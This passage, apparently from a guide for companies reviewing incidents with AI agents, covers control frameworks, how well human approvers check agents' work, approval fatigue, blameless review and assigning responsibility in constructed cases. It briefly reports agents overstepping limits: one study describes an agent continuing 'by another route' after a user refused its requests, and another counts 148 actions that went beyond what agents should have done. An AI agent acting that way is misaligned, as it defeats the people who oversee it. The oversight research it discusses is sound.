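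The agent must also be unable to change the threshold or clear an alert. Otherwise, an agent whose task is to finish onboarding could bypass the control. A human approver helps only if that person sees more than the agent's note that the vendor passed.

### What COSO now recommends

Many companies and their auditors design controls using a framework from the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission (COSO), which is sponsored by five American accounting and auditing associations. In February 2026, COSO published guidance on applying the framework to generative AI, including AI agents. The guidance is advisory, but auditors who already use the framework are likely to refer to it.

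COSO's *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI* (2026) recommends giving every AI tool a named owner with the authority to change it, and managing thresholds with the same discipline as other controlled systems. In one example, an agent matches accounting records and posts them automatically when its confidence is high enough. Changing that threshold requires approval from several people, logged evidence and a later check of sample transactions. COSO also lists a threshold register among the documents a company should be able to produce for automated transaction processing. With such a register, the constructed company's reviewers could have read why somebody set the threshold at 85.

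COSO also wants companies to separate the power to configure an AI system from the authority to approve its output. For anomaly-detection software, it recommends putting expiry dates on rules that suppress alerts and having two people authorise changes to the detection logic. An expiry date would have forced Bank of America to look again at alerts that its analysts had wrongly cleared. COSO also recommends testing the accuracy of monitoring systems against past cases.

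COSO's distinction between relying on AI and merely using it is helpful for financial reporting controls and could be extended to vendors. A company relies on AI if a manager approves a match after seeing only the AI's output, but not if the person in charge of the control repeats the match on all items or a sample. COSO expects more evidence when a company relies on AI, including the instructions, settings and model version.

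COSO sensibly asks management to set acceptable error rates, because the consequences of a missed match vary so much, but it gives no limit of its own. A company could therefore set a poor rate, follow the advice and still miss vendors. COSO also excludes conventional rule-based automation from this publication and refers readers to its existing guidance, so reviewers may need the new guidance for the onboarding agent and the older guidance for the screening software.

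### SR 26-2 and the gap for agents

On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other US banking agencies replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk, the danger of losses from decisions based on a model's output. The new letter, SR 26-2, also replaced a 2021 statement on models that banks use against money laundering. A footnote in the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) excludes generative and agentic AI from its scope as "novel and rapidly evolving".

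In the same footnote, the agencies tell banks to use their own risk management and governance to decide what controls such tools need, so an excluded agent still needs control. Other AI models remain in scope, but the agencies also exclude rule-based software that has no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it. If a large bank ran the constructed onboarding process, the agent would fall outside the guidance, and so, probably, would a screening program that only counted differing letters. A program that used a statistical model to estimate the likelihood of a match would fall inside it. The guidance might therefore cover one bank's screening program but not another's, even if both missed the same vendor at the same threshold.

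The guidance isn't binding, so this matters less than it seems. The agencies expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets and say they will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. They can still act against legal violations or unsafe practices that result from poor model management, and strict liability for sanctions violations still applies.

Some of its principles would suit an AI agent. The agencies recommend "effective challenge", meaning criticism from experts who are independent of the model's developers and influential enough to get the model changed. They advise further analysis before a bank uses a model for a new purpose. They also expect banks to validate products they buy, even if the seller withholds the code. A bank can do this for a screening program by testing it with altered names. Agents are harder to validate because their answers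 vary from run to run and the supplier may replace the underlying model. Those difficulties are a reason to write separate guidance for agents, but they don't justify leaving agents without any.

According to the law firm Davis Polk, the agencies promised to ask the public "in the near future" for information about banks' use of AI, including agents. In July 2026, *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI*, by the consulting firm CRA, still described that request as planned.

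## Judging the person who approved it

Companies that don't trust an agent to act alone usually have a person approve its actions. That approval is a control, like the screening software in the constructed vendor case, and reviewers can test it in much the same way. But an approver can lose their job over a mistake, so the review also has to decide whether the approval was a real decision or a formality.

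A signature shows that someone accepted the proposal, but not that they could have noticed the error or stopped it. The approver bears responsibility if they had enough time, the relevant information, the competence to judge it, the power to refuse and a realistic idea of how often the agent makes mistakes. If any of these was missing, reviewers should find out who arranged the work that way.

### What an approver needs

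In this invented example, a wholesaler's AI agent proposes payments to suppliers, and a clerk approves 300 of them in an eight-hour shift. If she takes no breaks, the time she has for each is:

8 × 3,600 ÷ 300 = 96 seconds

An employee who has to approve 300 payments in an eight-hour shift has 96 seconds for each, or 78 if the shift includes an hour for lunch and two 15-minute breaks. That is enough time to compare two totals, but opening the invoice, finding the order, confirming that the goods arrived and comparing the bank details with those on file might take four minutes. At that rate, even without breaks, she could check only 120 payments in a shift, and all 300 would take her 20 hours. Whoever set the workload decided, perhaps without doing the sum, that nobody would check most payments properly. The manager could have sent her only the 120 largest or most unusual payments and recorded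 that the other 180 went out without human approval.

The problem grows when one person supervises several agents. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) says it is crucial to determine how many agents an expert can oversee without excessive fatigue and with an acceptably low error rate. A company that has never tried to find this out should not assume that its supervisors can safely oversee the number of agents they have been assigned.

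Having enough time does not help an approver who cannot see what she is approving. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with agents that work on users' files, and found that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the agent's request for approval did not make clear what it was about to do. For example, a request to run a script called "setup.py" looks routine, but accepting it authorises whatever code the script contains.

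Business approvals can be just as opaque. In the hypothetical vendor case, an approver who saw only "screening passed" would have had no reason to stop. Seeing the score of 81 beside the restricted firm's name and address would have given them one.

People can lose competence they once had. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described it as an irony of automation that the more a machine does, the less its operator practises and the less prepared she is when it fails. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that AI agents have the same effect on the people who supervise them. A clerk who entered invoices by hand for ten years will probably recognise an odd one, but a successor who has only ever approved the agent's work may not. Seniority is a poor guide to competence, because experts also rely on AI too much, especially slightly outside their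 own field. The paper gives the example of an experienced developer who uses an agent to write in an unfamiliar programming language.

Almost every approval screen has a refuse button, so reviewers should look at what happened when people used it. If the clerk's manager overruled her last six refusals, or complained about the backlog each time, she had little power to refuse a seventh. The agent may also find a way around a refusal. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners decide what to let agents do, one interviewee refused several requests, but the agent carried on by another route. The interviewee could not tell whether it was still within the limit they had tried to set.

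Approvers also need to expect errors. A long run of correct suggestions encourages automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's suggestions even when they are wrong. Someone who has seen 5,000 good proposals in a row has reason to think the next will be good too. The company can make this worse by telling staff that the agent is "99% accurate" without adding that, at 300 proposals a day, this means about three errors daily.

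### Why "I checked it" is weak evidence

Most approvers will say they looked at the proposal, and most will believe it. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested how far such beliefs match what people do. They asked 36 people to complete programming tasks with a coding agent. Sometimes the agent's code was correct, sometimes it had a defect that made the automatic checks fail, and sometimes it had a defect the checks missed. The researchers recorded where participants looked, what they clicked and how confident they felt.

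Participants readily spotted faulty code when a check failed, but they often missed hidden defects, often with high confidence. Some ran only generic checks, some never produced evidence that could have revealed the defect, and others had the evidence but misread it. In earlier interviews with 12 regular AI users, several described continuing to prompt and approve without thinking about the content. One noticed this only when the AI cited an article that did not exist.

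The approver's account therefore has some of the same weakness as the agent's account of its own reasoning. She may be honest and still wrong about how carefully she looked. Reviewers should ask her what she compared, then check her answer against the records. They can test a claim such as "I checked the bank details" if the system logs which documents she opened.

### What approval times and refusals show

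Very short approval times are the clearest evidence that an approval was a formality. A person who reads 250 words a minute gets through about 400 words in 96 seconds, so nobody who approved a 6,000-word contract in that time had read it. Long times prove less, because the screen may have stayed open while the approver was on the phone. An average of 96 seconds per payment could mean steady work, or 19 approvals in two minutes and half an hour on one awkward supplier. Reviewers need the time for the disputed approval, the times around it and the approver's usual pace with similar items.

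*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) would use such records to help rate how autonomously an agent works. The paper is a working draft whose lead author used to head the US agency that supervises national banks. At one level of its proposed scale, a person must approve every material action. To claim that level, a company would need logs showing that its approvers take time, sometimes edit proposals and sometimes reject them. If the logs show constant reflexive acceptance, the agent belongs one level higher, among those that work alone and ask for help when uncertain, even if its settings require approval. The draft does not specify how many seconds or refusals are enough, and lists this as a question for further research.

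A refusal rate means little unless reviewers know how often the agent was wrong. Suppose the clerk approves 6,000 payments in 20 shifts and refuses none. If 1% of the proposals were wrong, she let about 60 errors through. But if only one in 10,000 was wrong, there is a 55% chance that all 6,000 were correct, in which case a perfect approver would have refused none either. Reviewers can estimate the error rate by rechecking a random sample of the payments she approved. If they recheck 300 and find nothing wrong, the error rate is probably below about 1%.

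The same caution applies to figures from AI companies. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of its coding agent approve 97% of the agent's permission requests. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many people click without reading, although it accepts that most requests are probably harmless. Users reject 39% of the agent's plans, but a plan gives people more to disagree with than a single command does, and they may reject one only because they prefer a different approach.

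Planted errors give firmer evidence, because whoever planted them knows the right answer. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. About 17% refused when the command appeared early in a session, but only about 5% did after 50 or more earlier requests.

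Anthropic published this result to justify replacing most permission requests with an automated check, so it had a commercial interest in finding that people perform badly. The testers also worked in a test environment with nothing of their own at risk, and people may be more careful with their employer's money. Low stakes are less likely to explain the decline over a session, since they were as low at the start as at the end. Reviewers should therefore note how many approvals came before the disputed one, and judge the clerk's 271st payment of the day differently from her fifth.

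Companies can run the same kind of test on their own staff. Hsu and colleagues suggest occasionally inserting harmless but plainly incorrect proposals, intercepting them before they take effect, and measuring how many the approvers catch. They also want safeguards against using the results to punish people. One good reason is that individual scores depend partly on luck. Someone who catches half of all errors will catch two or fewer out of ten planted ones about 5% of the time, so in a team of 20 such approvers, one will probably look careless by chance. Results for the whole team are more reliable, and low scores for everyone suggest a problem with the workload or the screen.

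### Approval fatigue

People who receive many approval requests often stop paying attention to them or turn them off. Engineers and researchers call this approval fatigue. According to Anthropic, by June 2026, 48% of active users of the command-line version of Claude Code had written rules that effectively let the agent run almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the permission checks switched off.

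If an employee has told the system not to ask again, reviewers have no approval of the disputed action to judge. They should instead examine that earlier instruction and establish who gave it, whether company policy allowed it, and whether an administrator could have prevented it.

People seem to supervise agents differently as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users let Claude Code work without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while people with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Over a similar range of experience, users went from interrupting the agent in 5% of turns to about 9%. Anthropic concludes that experienced users still oversee the agent, but do so by watching its work and stepping in when something goes wrong. *Let the Agent Do It?*, however, warns that people may approve repeatedly out of habit, fatigue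 or a need to keep moving, so repeated approval doesn't necessarily show that their trust has grown.

Both may be right about different people. But watching and interrupting works only if the harm is slow enough to stop or can be reversed. A programmer can usually undo a bad edit, but a clerk who notices a wrong payment ten seconds after it was sent is too late to stop it.

Letting people choose which requests they want to see does not necessarily help. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) describes an experiment in which some users wrote their own rules for when an agent had to ask permission. Agents in this group carried out 148 actions that went beyond what they should have done. Of these, 15 ran automatically. The agents asked permission for the other 133 (90%), as the rules required, and the users approved them.

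### When the AI has a job title

Most of the evidence on approval comes from programmers, whose work differs from that of managers who sign off budgets or contracts. Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) studied managers in *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, beginning with a survey of 1,261 managers, directors and executives in human resources and finance. Of these, 31% said their leaders presented AI as an employee or teammate, and 23% said their company listed AI agents on its organisation or workflow charts.

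The researchers then invited the same people to an experiment. Each participant had 20 minutes to review up to five documents containing planted errors. Finance managers received budget documents, and HR managers received job descriptions. The documents were the same for everyone in each field, but the researchers varied what they said about the author. Some participants read that they had used an AI tool to produce the drafts. Others read that the author was an employee who reported to them, either an AI called ALEX-3 or a human called Alex. Of the 857 participants, 813 passed an attention check.

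The label made no statistically significant difference to any of the main results across all 813 participants, but it did make a difference among managers whose companies already listed AI agents on their organization charts.

| Managers at companies with AI agents on the chart | Drafts from "an AI tool" | Drafts from "an AI employee" |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy score, from 0 to 1 | 0.44 | about 0.37 |
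| Asked for another reviewer when asking could cost them | 50% | about 72% |
| Share of accountability they gave themselves | 51% | about 42% |
| Share of accountability they gave the AI system | 19% | about 27% |

The "AI employee" label lowered the accuracy score by 16% and raised requests for further review by 44%. The score combines the share of errors a manager caught with the share of her objections that were correct. The share of errors caught alone fell from 37% to about 30%, a 19% drop. The researchers later published their findings in the Harvard Business Review, and BCG's *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026) summarises that article as reporting that managers found 18% fewer errors. HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*, which covers a July version of the paper, gives 16%. The figures probably differ because the versions use different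 measures.

These managers missed almost two-thirds of the errors even with the "AI tool" label, so a company that relies on managers' sign-off has a problem whatever it calls its software.

The same attitude appears in the researchers' interviews. Krass, in *Adding AI to the Org Chart?*, an article from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, describes a manager whose organisation had named an AI agent Kevin. When something went wrong, people would say "Kevin made a mistake. Why did Kevin make a mistake?" Starting a review with that question directs attention to the software and away from whoever gave Kevin the work and approved it.

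The rise in requests for another reviewer is harder to interpret. Matthew Kropp of BCG, one of the researchers, told Fortune that it meant people were "passing the buck" and making work for colleagues (Rogelberg, 2026, *Adding AI 'employees' is backfiring by creating new office scapegoats*). The experiment allows a kinder reading. Managers earned money by asking for another reviewer if they had caught fewer than half the errors, and lost money if they had caught more. Those who believed they were checking an AI employee's work did worse, so asking for help was more often the right choice. By the researchers' measure, the share of these managers whose choice matched their performance rose by about 17 percentage points. In a real company, a request for a second look can be a sensible admission of doubt, so reviewers should find out whether the first person explained the doubt or just forwarded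 the file.

If 23% of the 813 participants worked at companies with AI on the chart, the main findings rest on only about 190 people divided among three labels. The accountability results are statistically weaker than the others. Those companies were also larger and more enthusiastic about AI, although Wiles and colleagues found that company size, industry and AI use did not account for the pattern. Still, 66% of managers at companies with AI on the chart said that they reviewed AI-generated content more thoroughly, against 59% elsewhere.

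Reviewers should record how the company described the agent to the approver. If the agent had a name, a job title and a performance review, the approver may have believed she was supervising a colleague who was responsible for his own work. The people who chose that description contributed to her mistake, though this does not fully excuse her. Wiles told HCAMag that every agent should belong to a person who is responsible for what it does.

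### The moral crumple zone

Managers who blame Kevin let people off too lightly. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described the opposite failure, which she called the moral crumple zone. A car's crumple zone folds up in a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human takes the blame for a system they barely controlled, which protects the system and the organisation behind it.

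*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) discusses the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 and the crash of Air France flight 447 in 2009. At Three Mile Island, operators misread the state of the reactor partly because a control-room light showed only that the system had signalled a valve to close, and the valve was still open. On flight 447, ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots had to fly by hand in conditions they had rarely practised. The pilots made serious mistakes, but the designers and the airline had created the situation.

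A company can build a moral crumple zone without intending to. After an incident with an AI agent, it assigns a clerk to approve the agent's actions, which reassures customers and auditors. If it then gives her 300 approvals a day, she will prevent few errors, but she will be on record as having approved the next one. The company might tell a customer that the AI handled the payment and tell its board that the clerk approved it, without telling either about the manager who set her workload.

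Reviewers can test for this by asking what would have happened if the approver had worked carefully. Had the wholesaler's clerk spent four minutes on each payment, 180 suppliers a day would have waited for their money. If her manager would have told her to speed up, the company wanted her signature more than her judgment and cannot fairly complain that she approved payments without checking them carefully.

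### When blaming the approver is fair

An operator can be at fault for an error even when the organisation made it likely. In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the operator, whose job was to watch the road, had been distracted by her phone throughout the trip. It also criticised Uber for supervising its operators poorly and doing too little about the complacency that comes from watching a machine that usually works. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company, and the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. It was fair to blame her because she could see the road and could have braked, but it would have been unfair to blame her alone.

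It is fair to blame the approver if she could have made the check and chose not to. It is also fair if she dismissed a warning she understood, lent her login to a colleague, or certified that she had read documents she never opened. An approver who knew the workload made checking impossible and told nobody shares some of the blame. If she told her manager in writing and he ordered her to carry on, most of the blame is his.

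Her position in the company also matters. The same ten-second approval is worse from a finance director than from a clerk. The clerk cannot change her quota or redesign her screen, but a director who clears a week's approvals in ten minutes chose that pace, and she can delegate the work, demand better information or switch the agent off.

Knowing the outcome makes an error look more obvious than it was, so reviewers should test the disputed proposal on ten colleagues who have not heard about the incident. The colleagues should see it on the same screen, among ordinary proposals and at a similar point in the shift. If eight approve it, replacing the original approver will change little, but if nine refuse it, she needs to explain why she approved it.

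Suppose the wholesaler's clerk spent seven seconds on her 271st payment of the day, and the money went to a fraudster who had emailed the company a new bank account number. If the screen showed only the supplier's name and the amount, her approval was a formality, and the process owner should answer for the loss. But if the screen showed a warning that the account had changed that morning, the procedure required her to phone the supplier, and she had done so for four similar warnings earlier in the week, she is partly to blame. She knew such changes could be fraudulent, knew what to do and had the power to do it. The manager who gave her 300 payments to approve still has to explain why.

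## Dividing responsibility inside the company

By this stage the reviewers know what the software did, who authorized it to act and whether an approver could have caught the error. They still have to decide who in the company answers for what, and they should expect their colleagues to disagree.

### Who managers would hold responsible

The Wharton School and the research firm GBK Collective published *The Adaptive Advantage*, their fourth annual survey of American companies about AI, in October as Knowledge at Wharton's *2026 AI Adoption Report* (2026). More than 1,000 business leaders, from managers to owners, said who should answer when an AI agent makes a serious mistake. According to Entrepreneur's *Who's at Fault When AI Makes a Serious Mistake?*, about a quarter named the employee using the agent, another quarter that employee's manager, and a similar share the company's risk team.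 About 10% chose the vendor, and about 10% were unsure.

Some of this disagreement may come from the wording. Respondents who took "Who is responsible?" to mean who caused the error would name the employee, while those who took it to mean whose job it was to prevent the error might name the risk team. The respondents also had no particular error to consider. But many leaders may not have thought about the question before. According to the Vietnamese newspaper Báo Hà Tĩnh, Jeremy Korst, who helped lead the study, told Bloomberg that when he asked senior leaders who was accountable, they most often said they had never thought about it.

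Entrepreneur describes an incident that several of these answers can fit. A marketing employee at an American electronics company used AI to set and publish prices. A mistake in her instructions put a flagship device on sale at 85% off for three hours, and more than 700 customers ordered it. The employee wrote the instructions, her manager presumably let her publish prices without review, and a risk team could have set a cap on discounts. At a large retailer, a similar mistake sent false refund and cancellation messages to more than 18,000 customers in under six hours. That is more than 50 messages a minute, so a manager could have prevented the damage only by setting a limit beforehand. Both stories come from an executive at Teramind, which sells software for monitoring employees. The executive named neither company.

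Technology executives expect to be blamed when AI agents fail. Workato, which sells software for controlling companies' AI, commissioned a survey of 1,001 American IT decision-makers in May 2026, all at vice-president level or above in organisations with more than 1,000 employees. The Brazilian newspaper Estado de Minas, in *Executivos de TI esperam responder por falhas de agentes de IA*, reports that three in four thought their company would hold its IT leaders responsible if an agent broke internal policy, exposed data or harmed a customer. Fewer than half as many thought it would hold the supplier responsible. Nearly a quarter said their company would publicly blame the supplier after a serious incident, and more than a third said it would try to settle the matter quietly. Nearly a quarter also thought a serious public incident would force them to resign or step aside.

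These executives predicted whom their companies would blame, whereas the Wharton respondents said who ought to answer. The survey's sponsor also profits when IT leaders worry about being blamed. Still, two other surveys found the same worry. In Thoughtworks' *Global CIO Survey 2026* (2026), 90% of 3,200 chief information officers believed that central IT would ultimately take the blame for security or compliance failures in AI tools that other departments had bought on their own. In an IBM survey of 2,000 technology executives, reported in ITPro's *CIOs and CTOs are making high-stakes decisions with incomplete information*, two-thirds said they had to take responsibility for AI systems they could not realistically supervise. Thoughtworks and IBM both sell help with this problem, so the exact percentages deserve some caution.

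If these executives are right, many companies assign responsibility for errors by job title, even when other people have the power to prevent those errors. A review that does the same will quickly name someone responsible but do little to prevent more errors.

### Why people take the blame for a machine

An employee who worked with the agent may also accept more blame than the evidence supports. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four online experiments with a total of 1,801 people. Some participants read about two people who processed loans together at a bank, and others read about a person who did so with an AI system. They all learned that an internal investigation had found the team at fault, but not which member had made the mistake. They then rated the person's share of the responsibility on sliders from 0 to 100.

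| Study and mistake | Whose responsibility | Partner was human | Partner was AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: discriminatory lending | Participant's own | 41 | 48 |
| 2: falsified financial information | Another employee's | 51 | 65 or 66 |
| 2: wrong file numbers | Another employee's | 54 | 65 |
| 3: loans too large to repay | Participant's own | 48 | 59 |
| 4: discriminatory lending | Participant's own | 45 | 56 |
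| 4: discriminatory lending | Another employee's | 55 | 64 |

Participants always assigned the person more responsibility when the partner was an AI system, by 7 to 14 points. (The largest difference is probably 13, because the paper gives two figures for one average and its other results fit the lower one.) Participants judged a falsified record and a filing error similarly, so the size of the harm made no clear difference.

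Nyilasy and colleagues think this happens because people see AI as having little autonomy, which leaves the human as the one who could have chosen otherwise. In the second study, participants also rated how freely each team member could act, and these ratings accounted statistically for a little under half of the effect. But participants gave these ratings after assigning responsibility, so some may have adjusted them to match. The third and fourth studies found no support for two other explanations: that AI threatens people's sense of their own worth, and that people think AI lacks a mind.

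The participants were imagining these situations and had no job to lose. The researchers did not preregister the studies, meaning they did not publicly commit to their predictions and analyses before collecting the data. However, they have published the data and code, and the effect appeared in all four studies. A more serious limit for a company is that participants could divide responsibility only between the two team members, a person and a machine. They could not assign any to the manager who formed the team, the bank that wrote the lending procedure or the supplier.

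Other research has found that people shift blame towards the machine. Wiles and colleagues, for example, found that some managers gave themselves less of the accountability when they believed an "AI employee" had drafted a document. This is compatible with the results of Nyilasy and colleagues, who found that people blamed an AI partner, but less than they blamed a human one. In their first study, participants paired with an AI kept 48 points of blame for themselves and gave the software slightly more than half, while a human colleague in the same position received 59.

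The studies also described the software differently. Participants in the loan studies worked with "an AI system", while the managers in the other experiment supervised a system named ALEX-3. If people blame an agent more when it seems freer to act, then giving software a job title should shift more blame from the person to the software than a plain description would. An experiment that varied both the description and the type of partner could test this.

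The way somebody describes the agent can influence a review's finding before anyone has weighed the evidence. Reviewers can check themselves by rewriting the case with a temporary worker in place of the agent. Suppose a manager gave a temp an out-of-date policy and permission to pay any refund. Most reviewers would ask why the manager did that, and they should ask the same question when the manager did it with an AI agent. If a clerk says the error was all her fault, reviewers should test her statement as they would test an excuse.

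### Blameless review and just culture

Fear of punishment distorts evidence too. John Allspaw, who ran technical operations at the online marketplace Etsy, described the process in his 2012 essay *Blameless PostMortems and a Just Culture*. When a company punishes an engineer for contributing to a failure, her colleagues learn to keep the details of their own mistakes to themselves. Managers then know less about how people actually work, which makes the next failure more likely. Etsy therefore let engineers explain what they had done, expected and assumed without fear of punishment.

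Google's reliability engineers, who keep the company's services running, work in a similar way. In their 2016 handbook, *Site Reliability Engineering*, they tell reviewers to look for contributing causes without accusing any person or team of bad behaviour, and to assume that everyone meant well and did the right thing with the information they had.

This suits incidents with AI agents because the logs often leave out why people made their decisions. A log may show that somebody widened the agent's permissions in March, but only that person can explain that a colleague was ill and invoices were piling up. If she expects to lose her job, she may say she can't remember.

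The related idea of a just culture, which comes from aviation and medicine, also limits the protection. In a 2014 regulation on reporting aviation incidents, the EU described a culture in which people are not punished for decisions in keeping with their experience and training, but gross negligence, wilful violations and destructive acts are not tolerated. David Marx, an American engineer and lawyer who applied the idea to hospitals, advised managers to console people after an honest error, coach them out of a risky habit and punish only recklessness. A technician who loads the wrong policy file has made an honest error. One who never tests small changes, because nobody on the team does, has a risky habit. A director who knows that a change could send payments to the wrong customers but orders staff to skip the test may be reckless.

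Critics object that a blameless review can let everyone avoid responsibility. The physicians Robert Wachter and Peter Pronovost made this argument about hospitals in 2009. They wrote that blaming the system had helped hospitals learn from errors, but that many doctors still did not clean their hands reliably, even where the hospital had made it easy and taught them why. They wanted penalties for people who kept ignoring a rule that worked. In a business, a review can hide a director's order to skip a test behind a phrase such as "a gap in the release process", and the senior people who commission the review have the most to gain from such wording.

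AI makes it easier to leave no one responsible for a decision, since people can blame the software instead. In 2025, MIT Sloan Management Review's *Agentic AI at Scale* asked a panel of experts whether holding agentic AI accountable for its decisions required new ways of managing. 69% agreed, mostly because such systems act with more autonomy than earlier software. A quarter disagreed, and warned that treating AI as a special case could distract companies from holding people accountable. The minority has the better argument about responsibility. New software may need new limits and new records, but a company can introduce both and still hold people responsible for what the software does.

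Defenders of blameless review reply that explaining an error is separate from being punished for it. Allspaw wrote that Etsy's engineers were still "on the hook" for making the company safer. American aviation has separated the two since the 1970s. A pilot who breaks a rule unintentionally can report it to NASA, which removes the names and has no power to punish anyone. If the pilot reports within ten days and meets certain other conditions, the Federal Aviation Administration may still find that he broke the rule, but it will not fine him or suspend his licence. The protection does not cover deliberate violations, crimes or accidents.

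A company can copy this arrangement. The reviewers establish who decided what, and someone outside the review later judges whether anyone's conduct was reckless enough for discipline. Staff should know in advance what conduct can lead to discipline, because they will stop speaking candidly to reviewers if the company promises no punishment and then uses an interview to dismiss somebody.

The reply is convincing only if somebody has to explain the error to a person who can demand action. In the wrong-refund case, the process owner might explain it to the finance director, who can refuse to let the agent pay late refunds again until the process owner has corrected the link between the website and the agent's documents. That is a real consequence, though nobody has lost pay or a job. Without such a person, the critics are right, because explaining the error has no consequences.

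### Four questions for each person

Reviewers can divide responsibility by taking everyone who appears in the timeline or the chain of authority and asking the same four questions.

- What did they control? This means the settings, documents, staff or money they could change at the time. Permission records and the schedule of delegated authority are better evidence than an organisation chart.
- What did they know? Reviewers should count the warnings and messages the person had received by that date, and anything their job required them to find out.
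- What were they charged with? A job description, project approval or written handover may answer this. If none of them does, the reviewers should not invent a duty after the event.
- What could they have prevented? The answer should be a particular act, possible before the harm, that would probably have stopped it. "Been more careful" does not qualify.

Which answers are yes matters more than how many are. Someone who was charged with preventing the error has to explain it, even if they did nothing wrong, but whether they are to blame also depends on the other three answers. If someone was charged with a result but controlled nothing that affected it, the finding should concern whoever gave them the duty without the power. If someone could have prevented the error but had no duty to, the company may want to give them that duty in future, but has no reason to blame them now.

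If a sales department installs an agent without telling the vice-president of IT, and the agent sends customers' data to the wrong people, her responsibility depends on whether she knew that unapproved agents were in use and could block them. In the Workato survey, about six in ten IT executives agreed that IT had not formally approved most of the agents in use at their companies, so many of them know that the problem exists. If the vice-president knew about it, had the power to block unapproved agents and did nothing, not knowing about this one is a weak excuse. If she asked for that power in writing and the chief executive refused, most of the responsibility is his.

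Reviewers should not turn the answers into percentages. Causes that were all necessary for the error cannot be divided that way, and a figure such as "60% the manager" may lead people to argue about the number instead of the repair.

### The three constructed cases

The table applies the questions to the constructed cases of the late refunds, the missed renewal and the restricted vendor. It adds one constructed fact to the refund case. The reviewers' interviews show that the manager in charge of returns policy sent the new text to the web editor but not to the process owner, who knew that the agent worked from its own copy of the policy.

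| Person (all constructed) | Controlled | Knew | Charged with | Could have prevented the error? | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Refunds:** policy manager | The new rule and its starting time | The rule would change on Friday, but not that the agent had its own copy | Announcing policy changes | Yes, by telling the process owner | Answers for the missing notice |
| Process owner | The agent's documents and limits | The agent had its own copy, but not that the rule was changing | The agent's results | Yes, by linking the copy to the website | Explains the refunds and repairs the link |
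| Web editor | The returns page | The new text only | Publishing approved text | No | No fault |
| **Renewal:** manager of the former contract owner | Who took over his contracts | He had left in early July | Reassigning his work | Yes, by naming a successor before 2 November | Mainly to blame |
| Purchasing director | The agent's purpose and where its reports went | The agent only filed notices | Supervising the agent's use | Probably, by sending reports to a named person | Answers for the unread mailbox |
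| Finance clerk | Payment of the invoice | The invoice matched the contract | Checking invoices | No, the notice date had passed | No fault |
| **Vendor:** head of compliance | The screening rules | No record of what she considered | Choosing the threshold | Perhaps, by testing altered names | Must explain the missing reasons; blame unproven |
| Administrator | The installation | Nothing about what the software would miss | Installing the software | No, he had no say over the rules | No fault; may know where 85 came from |
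| Onboarding process owner | The agent's power to approve vendors alone | Nobody looked at scores below 85 | Vendor approvals | Perhaps, by sending near matches to a person | Explains the approval and changes the process |

In the refund case, the policy manager knew about the change and the process owner knew about the copy, but neither knew both. Under a just culture, both made honest errors, and the useful fix is to give the agent the same text as the website, so that nobody has to remember to send a message. The finding would be harsher if, after a similar slip in the spring, the process owner had asked to be told about every change, because the policy manager would then have known about the risk and ignored it.

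The renewal comes closest to a clear case of blame. The former owner's manager knew he had left, had the power to replace him, and had about four months to do so. She might answer that she never received a list of his contracts. That would be a reason to review how the company handles departures, but it was her job to ask for the list. The finance director could also have cancelled, but he is missing from the table because nobody had told him there was a decision to make and his job did not require him to check.

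The vendor case gives the weakest findings, although it probably carries the greatest legal risk. The company cannot show who considered the threshold of 85, or whether anyone did. The head of compliance controlled the rules, so reviewers can fairly hold her to the duty of recording a reason for the threshold. They should not decide whether she is to blame unless they find evidence that she knew how many altered names the software missed, because the score of 81 looks alarming only in hindsight.

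### Writing the finding

Even when a company divides responsibility well, its written account of an error can obscure who was responsible. "The AI handled it" has a machine as its subject, gives no date, and uses a verb that could mean almost anything. Reviewers can fix the sentence by stating who made each decision, by name or role, what they decided, and when.

For the constructed refunds, "The AI handled returns over the weekend and applied the wrong policy" could become:

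*On Friday at 17:00, the policy manager put the 30-day rule into effect without telling the process owner. The process owner had not linked the agent's copy of the policy to the website. From Saturday at 07:12 to Sunday at 22:48, the agent worked from the 60-day text and paid 137 refunds, worth $11,508, for goods bought more than 30 days earlier. In tests with the new text, it refused 131 of these requests and still paid six, which the reviewers are examining separately.*

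The agent is rightly still the subject of the last two sentences, because they describe what it did. Verbs such as "misjudged", "ignored" or "failed" are a problem because they turn an action into a fault.

An omission has no moment of its own, so the finding needs a deadline to give it one. "The AI handled the renewal" might become:

*The contract's owner left in early July. His manager did not name a successor before 2 November, the last day to give notice. The purchasing director had approved an agent to file vendors' notices, and its reports went to a shared mailbox that nobody had the job of answering. Nobody with authority decided whether to renew. On 1 January the contract renewed at $256,800, including $115,560 for seats that nobody was using.*

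The vendor case shows what to do when the evidence runs out:

*Somebody using the administrator's login set the alert threshold at 85 on the day of installation. The company has no record of who chose the number or why. The onboarding process owner allowed the agent to approve any vendor that raised no alert. The agent approved a restricted company with a score of 81, and the company paid it $64,000 before a bank noticed.*

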